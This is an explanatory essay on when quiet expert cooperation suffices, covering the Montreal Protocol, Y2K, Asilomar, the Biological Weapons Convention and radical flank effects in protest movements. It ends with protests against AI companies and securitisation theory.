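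The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which would close the gap left in 1963, is still not in force because nine of the states that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so. Von Hippel and colleagues judge that every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has nonetheless kept to it since 1998. Schneider (2025) disagrees in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*, citing State Department reports that Russia has carried out experiments with a small nuclear yield. Von Hippel and colleagues reply that the Trump administration has published no evidence of Russian tests and that its seismic evidence against China is ambiguous. As in 1963, the argument is about explosions too small to identify with confidence from a distance.

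## When has quiet expert cooperation been enough?

Scientists helped make Cold War arms control possible, but protesters and frightened leaders also pushed for it, so it is hard to say what the scientists could have done alone. The rescue of the ozone layer looks like a clearer example of experts succeeding quietly, but its participants disagree about the cause. Diplomats credit expert negotiation, while campaigners credit shoppers who gave up hairspray for fear of skin cancer.

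### How experts gain influence

Political scientists who credit the experts usually start from the idea of an epistemic community, developed by Peter Haas, an American scholar of international relations. It is a network of recognised experts who share an understanding of a problem and advise governments on it. Haas (1992) writes in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, that members hold the same values, agree on what causes the problem, use the same standards of evidence and want to apply their knowledge to the same practical end. They may come from several disciplines. A whole profession usually doesn't qualify. Economists, for example, share methods but disagree about what governments should do.

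Such a group gains influence because officials are uncertain. A minister who doesn't understand how a gas behaves fifteen miles up, or what other countries will do about it, cannot work out what is in her country's interest. She needs someone to explain how the process works and what each policy would lead to, more than she needs more data. The experts who explain this also shape her view of her country's interest. If several governments consult members of the same network, their policies begin to converge.

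In the last step, governments delegate work to the experts, who take posts in ministries and international secretariats and write their assumptions into the rules. Haas expects cooperation to persist through these institutions even after the balance of power that first supported it has changed. If he is right, experts can give policy some of the durability that public alarm doesn't provide.

Haas accepts that states' power limits what experts can achieve. He cites John Ikenberry's study of the British and American economists who planned the world economy after the Second World War. Ikenberry found that expert agreement prevailed only on matters kept away from "the political whirl".

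### Hairspray

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper on chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. These gases were cheap, non-toxic and hard to ignite, and manufacturers used them in spray cans, refrigerators, foam and, later, electronics. Almost nothing near the ground breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen, and a second reaction then frees the chlorine to repeat the process. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules this way. Losing ozone would be dangerous because it absorbs the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

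The best-known case of expert influence began with two experts alarming the public. Molina and Rowland called for a ban at a press conference that September, although they had only combined other people's measurements with their own calculations and nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone. Newspapers took up the story, and a character in the television comedy *All in the Family* scolded his wife about her hairspray.

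Americans started buying fewer sprays. NJIT's *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion* reports that Johnson Wax, the country's fifth-largest producer of aerosol cans, gave them up within about a year, and that Oregon banned sprays containing CFCs. By October 1978 the federal government had banned nearly all other CFC sprays. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps.

The warning was a nearly ideal fear appeal because people already dreaded skin cancer and anyone could switch to a roll-on deodorant. Manufacturers could switch too, because hydrocarbon gases worked as propellants and often cost less. Refrigerators had no such easy alternative, and the American government did not restrict them.

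The ban affected campaigners much as the 1963 test ban had. It dealt with the CFC products people handled every day, and most people stopped thinking about the other uses, which kept growing. By 1984, American and world CFC production had passed their pre-ban levels.

Officials who wanted to go further faced a technical obstacle, which Edward Parson, who studies environmental law and policy, describes in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Two early American studies, by the RAND research institute and the National Academy of Sciences, relied heavily on surveys, interviews and advice from industry. RAND concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by no more than 25%, whatever the price, and the academy put the limit at 50%. People who thought deeper cuts were possible did not know enough about factories to prove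 it.

### From Vienna to Montreal

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, promising to cooperate on ozone research but setting no limits on CFCs. The danger had come to seem less pressing. In 1979 the National Academy of Sciences had estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered the figure to between 2% and 4%.

Two months after the Vienna Convention was signed, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this. NASA soon produced satellite maps of the loss, and the "ozone hole" became one of the few atmospheric problems newspapers could show in a picture.

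Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two weeks before NASA announced the results that settled what caused the ozone hole. This timing supports Pielke, who objects in *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges* to the common account that scientists explained the hole and governments then acted on the explanation. Susan Solomon, an American atmospheric chemist, proposed in 1986 that chlorine reacted on the surfaces of icy clouds over Antarctica, and she led an expedition there that year. But other scientists still blamed winds or the solar cycle until research flights in August and September 1987 settled the question. The treaty's negotiators had agreed to leave the hole out of their calculations.

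In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the Environmental Protection Agency for failing to regulate CFCs. American manufacturers therefore faced new limits at home that their foreign competitors would escape. In 1986 about 150 scientists from 11 countries completed a joint assessment of the ozone layer. Officials, scientists and company staff also discussed possible controls at informal workshops that year. That September DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, said it would support international limits.

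Fear of skin cancer still influenced the American government. The EPA estimated that without controls, Americans alive at the time or born before 2075 would suffer over 150 million extra cases and more than 3 million extra deaths. Newspapers reported that Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, preferred a programme of hats and sunglasses, and the resulting ridicule damaged his side of the argument. Ronald Reagan, who had recently had a skin cancer removed from his nose, backed the negotiators.

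On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. Rich countries would halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and poorer ones would get ten more years. Members would stop trading CFCs with countries that stayed out, which made staying out expensive. The cuts were still too small to stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere, which the EPA had calculated would require emissions to fall by about 85%.

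### How the limits tightened

The signatories of the Montreal Protocol expected to revise it. They agreed to review its limits at least every four years with the help of expert panels, and a two-thirds majority could speed up cuts to gases already on the list without every parliament having to ratify a new agreement. In 1990 they decided to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. Parson (1998), in *The Montreal Protocol*, calls this an adaptive regime, meaning that the members set a goal while accepting that they could not yet know everything they would need to do to reach it.

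In Parson's account, the panel on technology removed the obstacle that had stopped earlier efforts. Many of its members were engineers from companies that used CFCs. They knew what their factories could do without and, unlike the producers, had no CFC sales to protect. AT&T, for example, found that it could clean circuit boards with a solvent made partly from orange peel. Companies willingly lent their engineers because the panels let them learn how others were solving the same problem. As the panels reported more alternatives, governments tightened the limits, and more companies then looked for replacements.

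The same forum later dealt with a problem the replacements had caused. Many companies had switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but trap a great deal of heat. In 2016 the members met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to cut HFCs as well. The World Meteorological Organization expects the Kigali Amendment to prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

### Experts, fear or substitutes?

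In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas (1992) gives the main credit for the ban to a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials. They collected evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped both write their policies. Their methods ranged from persuading individuals to taking over the channels through which governments made decisions. They changed the choices facing other governments and companies by winning over the United States and DuPont.

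Pielke's point about dates does little to weaken Haas's theory, since Haas argued that officials listen to experts because the facts are unsettled. A bigger problem is whom Haas included in the expert community. According to UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, he counted Rowland, Molina and NASA's Robert Watson as members, but also two State Department officials, Richard Benedick and John Negroponte. If Benedick, the chief American negotiator, belonged to the community, it is partly circular to say that the community influenced the American negotiating position.

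DuPont's behaviour is better evidence for Haas. Early in March 1988 its chairman told a group of senators that the science did not justify ending CFC production. Later that month a NASA panel reported that ozone had also thinned over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The company had strong financial reasons to hold out and the public had heard little new, so the reversal is hard to explain without the panel's report.

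Karen Litfin, another political scientist, doubts that findings persuade anyone by themselves. Litfin (1994), in *Ozone discourses*, argues that "knowledge brokers" chose which findings to present and how. For example, EPA staff turned attention from the disputed forecasts of ozone loss to the simpler question of how large a cut would stop chlorine from building up. According to India Environment Portal's *Science backs the politically correct*, a review of her book, she regards the contest between rival bodies of knowledge as the critical factor in the negotiations. Litfin also thinks the ozone hole mattered in Montreal despite the agreement to ignore it, and she is surely right, because negotiators still know about a fact they have left out of their calculations.

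The sociologist Reiner Grundmann goes further in *Ozone and climate governance* (2018), disputing both that science drives policy and that scientists have to present policymakers with a unified view. Europe's record supports him. British and French officials could read the same papers as the Americans, yet they resisted deep cuts for years while their chemical companies exported CFCs, so expert advice alone cannot explain why the governments took opposite positions.

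Solomon's own explanation gives the public a larger role. In her 2024 book *Solvable*, she argues that societies deal with environmental problems when the danger feels personal, people can perceive it, and practical remedies exist. Skin cancer, the satellite pictures and the roll-on deodorant fit these conditions well. But such conditions are easy to find once the outcome is known, and her account explains the American spray-can ban better than the meetings of the 1990s, which few voters followed.

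Other writers emphasize the role of business. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that companies' control of technology gave them power over what governments could achieve. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* holds that alternatives to CFCs had begun to make regulation easier long before the Montreal Protocol. That is true of sprays, but in 1987 nobody was selling a good replacement for the CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners. DuPont had stopped its research on one in the early 1980s because customers would not pay more for it, and resumed the work when limits on CFCs looked likely. The replacement reached the market around 1990, so in this case regulation came first.

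Different causes seem to have mattered at different times. Public fear led to the removal of CFCs from American spray cans. It also created a threat of further regulation, which gave American companies a reason to want a treaty that bound their rivals too. Experts, including some inside government, then shaped the treaty, and after 1987 they were mainly responsible for making it strict enough. Throughout, the pace of change depended on the price and supply of substitutes. Quiet cooperation came closest to being enough after the signing, when it had a legal framework that public alarm had helped create.

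### The ozone layer in 2026

Every country has now joined the Protocol, and together they have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. If current policies stay in place, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from the 2022 scientific assessment, cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

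The ozone hole in a single year can mislead in either direction about the long-term trend. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, attributes its size to unusually strong winds around the pole and says it would have been even larger if chlorine had been at its 2000 levels.

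A more lasting concern is that the treaty still lets chemical companies make ozone-depleting gases as feedstocks, the raw material for other chemicals. Negotiators granted this exemption because they assumed that only 0.5% would leak and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, put typical leakage at 3.6% and find that production has grown. They estimate that continued leakage at that rate could delay recovery over the middle latitudes, where most people live, by about seven years. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstocks and space debris together could push full recovery towards the 2070s.

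### The year-2000 bug

Many older computers stored a year as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. In 1993 the Canadian engineer Peter de Jager publicised the problem in an article called "Doomsday 2000", and by 1999 some people were storing food and cash. Programmers did the tedious work of searching old code for dates, correcting them, and setting the clocks on test machines forward to see what failed. Lawyers had been advising companies to keep quiet about their faults, so in 1998 Congress limited the liability of companies that shared information. That December officials from more than 120 countries met at the United Nations to compare their preparations.

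The consultancy Gartner estimated the worldwide cost of fixing the Y2K bug at between $300 billion and $600 billion. Sceptics, including the Australian economist John Quiggin, argue that much of the money was wasted. Italy, Russia and South Korea had done far less to prepare than the United States or Britain, as had millions of small businesses, but they had few serious failures. For many of them, it was cheaper to wait for something to break and then fix it.

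In February 2000, a special committee of the US Senate explained why countries that started their Y2K repairs late had still avoided widespread failures. These countries relied less on computers and could copy repairs that others had already paid for. Software companies had also corrected their products for all customers, including those who had prepared poorly. Testing had exposed real faults, but it missed a few. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women, and a ground station for American spy satellites stopped working properly for several days.

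The committee's answer explains the differences between countries fairly well, but it is weaker on small firms in rich countries, which used computers heavily and mostly came through unharmed. Repairing big, old systems at banks, utilities and government departments was probably worth the money, because so much depended on them and a failure would have taken weeks to fix. Much of the spending elsewhere probably wasn't worth it. Public fear helped computer staff get their budgets approved, but executives who worried about being blamed for a disaster had little reason to ask which repairs they could skip.

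The bug was also unusually well suited to quiet cooperation. Everyone knew the date, owners could test their own machines, and a bank that ignored the problem would itself have suffered. Governments mainly had to share information. By contrast, a company could profit from CFCs while the harm fell on everyone, so protecting the ozone layer required a treaty.

### Asilomar and Cambridge

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to hold off on the riskiest experiments, and researchers generally complied. The following February about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume the experiments.

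They agreed to match precautions to risk. Experiments that looked harmless could go ahead on an ordinary bench, while more worrying ones needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. They ruled out a few experiments altogether. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these ideas into guidelines, and laboratories that broke them risked losing their grants.

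Few groups of experts have restrained themselves so visibly. But the organisers had kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, and let scientists judge the risks of their own work. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that "they were making public policy. And they were making it in private".

In 1976, Harvard planned a laboratory for moderately risky experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held crowded public hearings at which Harvard scientists argued with one another. The city council halted the work and appointed a board of residents, including a nurse, a structural engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business. After months of study, the board unanimously recommended letting the research proceed with somewhat stricter safeguards than the NIH required. The council wrote the board's recommendations into law in February 1977.

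Many biologists had dreaded the hearings, but the residents reached a position close to the scientists' own. The residents also gave the research a local legitimacy that Asilomar had not, and biotechnology companies later settled in Cambridge partly because its rules were clear. Congress considered several bills on the subject but passed none, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines from 1978 as experience accumulated.

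No one has traced an epidemic to this research. The danger was probably slight, since the experiments continued safely after the rules loosened. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called the whole affair a mistake. But he was judging with knowledge that nobody had at the time, and a pause of some months was a small sacrifice for gaining it.

### A treaty without inspectors

The public paid little attention to the Biological Weapons Convention, which governments signed in 1972. There had been some alarm earlier, notably in 1968, when thousands of sheep died near an army site in Utah that tested nerve gas. But the decisive work took place inside governments. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, lobbied officials he knew, and President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969. Nixon's military advisers put up limited resistance, because germs were unreliable on a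 battlefield and the United States had nuclear weapons.

The convention bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, had a veto.

Within about two years of signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian organisation that developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading Soviet biochemist, helped persuade the leadership that the new genetics had military uses. The Soviet programme as a whole eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

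In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Meselson was honest and well connected, but he could not visit the site, so in the 1980s he wrongly judged that explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he took a team to the city. They found that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, and published the evidence in 1994. By then two senior scientists from Biopreparat had defected, and President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the programme existed.

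More public attention in 1972 might not have helped, because Western protesters had no way to see inside Soviet laboratories and it was dangerous for Soviet citizens to ask about them. Inspection is difficult even with access, since a vaccine factory can use much the same equipment as a weapons plant. Governments negotiated a system of inspections from 1995 to 2001, when the Bush administration rejected the draft, saying it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats.

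### Conditions for success

Writers explaining the Montreal Protocol's success usually mention the small number of producers, the ease of measuring compliance, the affordable substitutes and the regular revision of the rules. The other cases had different combinations of these advantages.

| Case | Who had to act | Could outsiders check? | Cost of complying | How the rules changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
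| Ozone layer | About twenty main producers and many users | Yes, by sampling the air | Fell as substitutes appeared | Regular meetings advised by expert panels |
| Year-2000 bug | Millions of organisations | Rarely, but owners could test their own systems | High, though owners gained from the repairs | No lasting rules needed |
| Genetic engineering | A limited number of laboratories | Partly, through funders and local committees | Low | NIH revised its guidelines |
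| Biological weapons | A few powerful governments | No | Low for countries with nuclear weapons | Periodic conferences, with no inspectors |

Measurement looks like the most important of the four. The Biological Weapons Convention involved few governments and required them to give up something that most of their generals could do without. It still failed to stop the largest programme, because the government running it could cheat for two decades without anyone proving it. CFCs are much harder to hide. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of CFC-11 were rising years after production should have stopped. Air samples from South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell. Dhomse, Feng and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* that ten years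 of such production would have delayed the end of the ozone hole by a few years.

Quiet cooperation depends less on having few actors when each one gains from acting, as with the year-2000 bug. But four famous cases are too few to rank the conditions confidently, and quiet efforts that failed early are less likely to have become famous.

### What quiet work leaves exposed

Kennedy's complaint about private policy-making applies beyond Asilomar, because people outside a closed meeting cannot tell what the experts left off the agenda. Secrecy can help officials at an informal workshop explore a compromise without seeming to concede it. But it requires the public to trust the participants, and Cambridge residents were willing to do so only after some of them had examined the plans.

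Industry can also shape the rules in its favor when few others are paying attention. The ozone panels needed company engineers because nobody else knew the factories, and the earlier American studies show how badly the same dependence can turn out. Rich countries were supposed to stop using methyl bromide, a pesticide that destroys ozone, by 2005. Strawberry and tomato growers said they had no workable alternative, and that year the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of the amount it had used in 1991. Few voters have heard of these exemptions or of the feedstock exemption, which has lasted since 1987 although the assumptions behind it turned out to be wrong.

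Money is the other weak point. The treaty's members pay into a fund that helps poorer countries comply. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, they agreed on $695 million for the next three years, down from $965 million for the previous three. Nearly half of the new total is unspent money carried over, which suggests that the fund was not desperately short, so the cut may do little harm. Monitoring is in more trouble. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports WMO's warning that scientists are losing the ability to track the long-term recovery. The members discussed new stations in Kigali, particularly for the global South, where there are few, but could not agree on how host countries would run them.

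## Do disruptive protests help or hurt moderate campaigners?

People who work quietly on a danger can't choose who else campaigns against it. An adviser may spend a year persuading a ministry to pay for safety tests, only for protesters she doesn't know to chain its doors shut over the same danger. The minister might now see her as the reasonable person to deal with, or might decide that everyone on her side is a nuisance.

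A radical group can raise or lower support for the moderate groups on its side, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. Support can rise through contrast, when a moderate group looks more reasonable beside one that blocks roads, or fall through contamination, when people blame the whole cause for what its most extreme supporters do.

### Following the money

The American sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect" in 1984, concluded that black radicals had helped moderate civil rights groups raise money. Many people believed that militants in the 1960s had hurt these groups by provoking a white backlash. Haines tested this with figures on the outside income of seven organisations from 1952 to 1970, ranging from the cautious National Urban League to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee. The moderates' income generally rose from 1957, while donations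 to the two most radical groups fell after 1965. He added that the major civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965, passed during a racial crisis, met demands that moderate groups had been making for years.

The evidence is patchy. Morgan (1990), reviewing Haines's book in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, notes that 46% of the income figures are estimates or missing. Haines also left the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims out of his accounts, although he argued that their growing appeal had made the moderates more acceptable. Even complete accounts would not show why people gave. Some donors may have been frightened of the militants, but others had seen television footage of police attacking peaceful marchers and might have given anyway.

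### Two groups, one movement

Experiments avoid part of this problem, because the researcher decides who reads about which group. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran one experiment on animal rights and one on climate change, with 2,772 people in all. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers varied the first group's demands and tactics separately, and kept the description of the second, moderate group the same. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one. The group either held marches and teach-ins, or damaged oil companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars.

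Support for the moderate climate group averaged 73 out of 100 among people who had read about the stone-throwers and 69 among those who had read about the marchers. Willingness to attend its events or sign its petitions was also higher in the first group, at 53 compared with 49. The effect was about the same size in the animal rights experiment, around d = 0.14, which is roughly half the average effect of a fear appeal. Radical demands did not raise support for the moderate group in either experiment. Participants who had read about radical tactics saw the moderate group as less radical and identified with it more, as the contrast explanation predicts. This was true of both Republicans and Democrats.

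In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered the score of the group that used them by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale and raised the moderate group's score by 0.24. The moderate group gained 0.42 points when the group using radical tactics had modest demands and 0.05 when it had extreme ones, although chance could explain that difference.

Simpson and colleagues point out that their participants read about the two groups one after the other, which invites comparison. Someone who hears about a blockade in March and a petition in June may just be left with a bad impression of climate activists in general. Also, because every participant read about two groups, the experiments compare having a radical neighbour with having a peaceful one. They can't show whether a moderate group would be better off alone.

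### The activist's dilemma

Two of the same researchers had already found that extreme protest can damage a cause. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff's *The activist's dilemma* (2020) reports six experiments in which movements lost support when their activists used tactics such as blocking highways or vandalising property. Participants thought the protests immoral, felt less connection with the protesters and identified less with the movement. Sharing the protesters' politics did little to soften these reactions. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, conservatives thought less of anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic, and liberals thought less of protesters who held up cars taking Donald Trump's supporters to a campaign event.

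The dilemma is that actions that lose public support can also win attention and put pressure on institutions. The six experiments measured only the loss of support, and the researchers relied on earlier work for evidence of the benefits. In a pilot survey, 114 of 121 activists were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and their answers to further questions suggested that they expected such tactics to win the public over.

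These results are compatible with the radical flank experiments because they measure opinions of the disruptive protesters, while the radical flank experiments measure opinions of moderate campaigners. A person can think less of the protesters while thinking more of the moderates.

Studies disagree about whether disruptive protests also reduce support for the cause itself. They did in five of the six dilemma experiments, but Simpson and colleagues found no such fall. Neither did Nylund and colleagues, whose studies of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain feature in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). In those studies, blockades and spray paint hurt the activists' reputation, with no sign of harm to the wider climate movement. One possible explanation is that most people made up their minds about climate change years ago. The Stanford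 researchers don't expect an extreme protest to change opinions on a question people have long debated in moral terms. If that is right, disruptive protests are more likely to reduce support for a newer cause.

### Just Stop Oil

The British group Just Stop Oil, founded in 2022, wanted the government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. That November, its activists spent a week climbing gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopping traffic. Social Change Lab, a research group that knew the dates in advance, had the polling company YouGov survey 1,741 people just before the protest and 1,415 of them again just after. Ostarek and colleagues published the research in a journal in 2024.

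Support for Friends of the Earth, a more conventional environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more also tended to increase their support for Friends of the Earth more, but the link was weak. At the rate the researchers estimated, the average growth in awareness would explain about a third of the small average rise in support.

The survey also had no comparison group, and a United Nations climate summit opened the same week. People who followed the news closely would have heard more about both the summit and Just Stop Oil. Social Change Lab replies that if the summit were responsible, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil should also have gone with more support for climate policies, and it did not. It went with slightly less support, especially among people who initially had little sympathy for Friends of the Earth, but this too could be chance.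 Three earlier surveys that Social Change Lab commissioned around protests in spring 2022 found no loss of support for climate policies.

Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, studied the group's whole three-year campaign and found that it got far more press than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth. In April 2023 its stunts drew more coverage than a London climate march at least a hundred times larger than any of its protests. But the coverage was mostly about the disruption. In a survey of 250 people that July, 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could say fairly accurately what it wanted. In a separate poll, 16% of the public had a favourable view of it.

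The campaign helped put its issue on the agenda. British newspapers ran 106 articles mentioning oil or gas licences in March 2023 and 1,304 in August. The increase followed a surge in coverage of the protests. Public support for a ban on new licences fell that summer, then recovered by early 2025. Berglund and colleagues blame the fall on the Conservative government's arguments about energy security, since few voters knew what Just Stop Oil was asking for. That is plausible, but the effect of those arguments is hard to separate from the effect of the protests, because ministers used the protesters in their arguments. Grant Shapps, the energy secretary, called the opposition Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil".

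Shapps was deliberately trying to cause contamination, but he doesn't seem to have succeeded. Labour won the 2024 election and kept its promise to ban new licences, and Just Stop Oil declared victory and ended its disruptive protests. Nobody can say whether Labour would have adopted the policy anyway. Two of the three researchers had belonged to other civil disobedience groups, but their finding that the campaign was neither effective nor counterproductive in moving public opinion does not favour the activists.

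The clearest harm to other campaigners came through the law. The government cited Just Stop Oil to justify new restrictions on protest, which also apply to peaceful marchers from other movements. A survey of Friends of the Earth's popularity would not measure this harm. Voters were more willing to punish Just Stop Oil than to support harsh punishment in general. Only 29% favoured prison for non-violent but disruptive protest when pollsters didn't name anyone, but a majority later approved of the jail sentences that Just Stop Oil's members received.

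### Does it reach the negotiating table?

All of this concerns public opinion, which may matter little to a campaigner who negotiates in private. She needs a few officials or executives to take her calls and offer her something.

The threat of disruptive protest could help a moderate campaigner. Baron, Neale and Rao's *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (2016) combines a mathematical model with an online experiment in which companies face one confrontational activist and one cooperative one. The more harm the confrontational activist could do, the more the companies offered to work with the cooperative one. Something similar happened with the INF Treaty, when officials made Moscow a generous-sounding offer partly to calm frightened publics in Western Europe. But in the experiment, a deal with the cooperative activist also kept the confrontational one from targeting the company. Real moderates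 can seldom promise that because they don't control the disruptive protesters, and a company that expects a blockade whether or not it signs a deal has less reason to sign.

Companies prefer to work with moderates. The Rotman School of Management describes research by Kate Odziemkowska on 500 large American companies and 136 environmental groups between 1988 and 2012. The companies and groups clashed more than 1,800 times but also formed 357 partnerships, mostly involving groups that wanted to reform existing practices. This fits the idea that radicals drive companies towards moderates, but companies might favour moderates even without radicals.

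Disruptive protests can also hurt moderates by leading officials to stop talking to anyone associated with the cause. Walton College's *The Business and Politics of Radical Protest* describes how extreme activists can become an easy strawman for politicians and regulators who already want to resist change. *The Radical Flank Revisited*, a study of American hydropower licences from 1987 to 2019, argues that whether radical activists help or hurt moderates depends on how much discretion a regulator has, because discretion affects how accountable regulators are to the public.

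None of these studies recorded whether officials cancelled meetings with moderates after a disruptive protest. This is a serious gap, since losing access is what quiet campaigners fear most. British ministers, for example, publish lists of the outside groups they meet, so a researcher could compare the lists from before and after a blockade.

### Protests against AI companies

The two best-known AI protest groups differ in tactics and demands. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international agreement to pause training of the most powerful AI systems, and protests only within the law. Stop AI, an American group, wants a permanent ban on AI that could outdo humans at most things. It practises non-violent civil disobedience, mainly by blocking the entrances to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. If the radical flank experiments apply here, Stop AI's blockades affect PauseAI's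 reputation more than Stop AI's call for a permanent ban does.

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, one of Stop AI's founders, went on hunger strike outside the San Francisco office of Anthropic, another leading AI company. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind in London. Neither company stopped its work. The activist's dilemma experiments have little bearing on hunger strikes, because their definition of extreme protest covers actions that are harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, and a hunger striker on a pavement mainly harms himself.

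Protests became more confrontational in August 2026. Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old Stop AI protester who had locked OpenAI's doors (International Business Times UK, *Regain Your Humanity*, 2026), received a 14-day sentence (Al Bawaba, *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69*, 2026). The same month, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before being hauled out (Wilkins, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, 2026). *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue* (Bishop, 2026) describes a more comic protest near Seattle, where demonstrators in hot pink vests carried balloons into the company's lobby and sang "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI".

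In November 2025 Stop AI announced that one of its founders had assaulted another member and renounced non-violence, and that the victim feared the founder might get a weapon and attack AI company staff. The group expelled him and told the police, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. In April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. PauseAI condemned the attack, but the suspect had posted on its public chat server, which made it easy for critics to link the group to the attack.

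Condemning violence is right whatever it does for a group's image, and it may also be good tactics. Simpson and colleagues expect the contrast between moderates and radicals to grow stronger when moderates openly distance themselves, and to weaken or even reverse when opponents persuade the public that the two are one group. The worst behaviour in their experiments was damaging property, throwing things at cars and advocating violence, so it would be reckless to assume that a moderate group also benefits when somebody tries to burn down an executive's house.

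None of the experiments described here involved AI, and there are reasons to expect that disruptive protests are more likely to hurt moderates on AI than on climate. Social Change Lab suspects that moderates benefit most in large movements, where the public can easily tell the factions apart. Friends of the Earth has been a household name in Britain for decades, but few people could explain how the groups PauseAI, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race differ. Opinions about AI are also newer than those about the climate, so a bad impression of the protesters may spread more easily to their demands.

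On the other hand, few people may be watching AI protests. More than nine in ten British adults said they had heard of Just Stop Oil by the end of its motorway protest, and the effect on Friends of the Earth was still tiny. On 20 October 2026, a new coalition called Irreplaceable held a lawful walkout in 50 American cities and college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development. Its founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions. About two dozen people came to the rally outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026).

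## Can fear of a danger speed up a race towards it?

AI protests have so far been too small to frighten a government. A campaign that did frighten one might speed up the race, because ministers who believe that a new technology could kill millions have two sensible responses. They can agree with other countries to hold it back, or they can try to get it before a rival does, since a technology that could destroy a country could also be used to defeat one.

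### Declaring a threat

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in their 1998 book *Security*. A "securitising actor", usually a political leader, declares that something threatens the survival of a "referent object" (the thing to be protected, such as a state, a national identity or an ecosystem). The attempt succeeds only if the audience agrees, and the actor can then take exceptional measures.

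E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook introduction, uses the example of France after the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015. President François Hollande said France was at war with an army of jihadists, and announced border controls and a state of emergency. The security forces gained controversial new powers, and France stepped up its air strikes in Syria. Securitisation theorists ask how the attacks came to count as an act of war, without denying that the attackers were dangerous, because a different description might have led to a different response.

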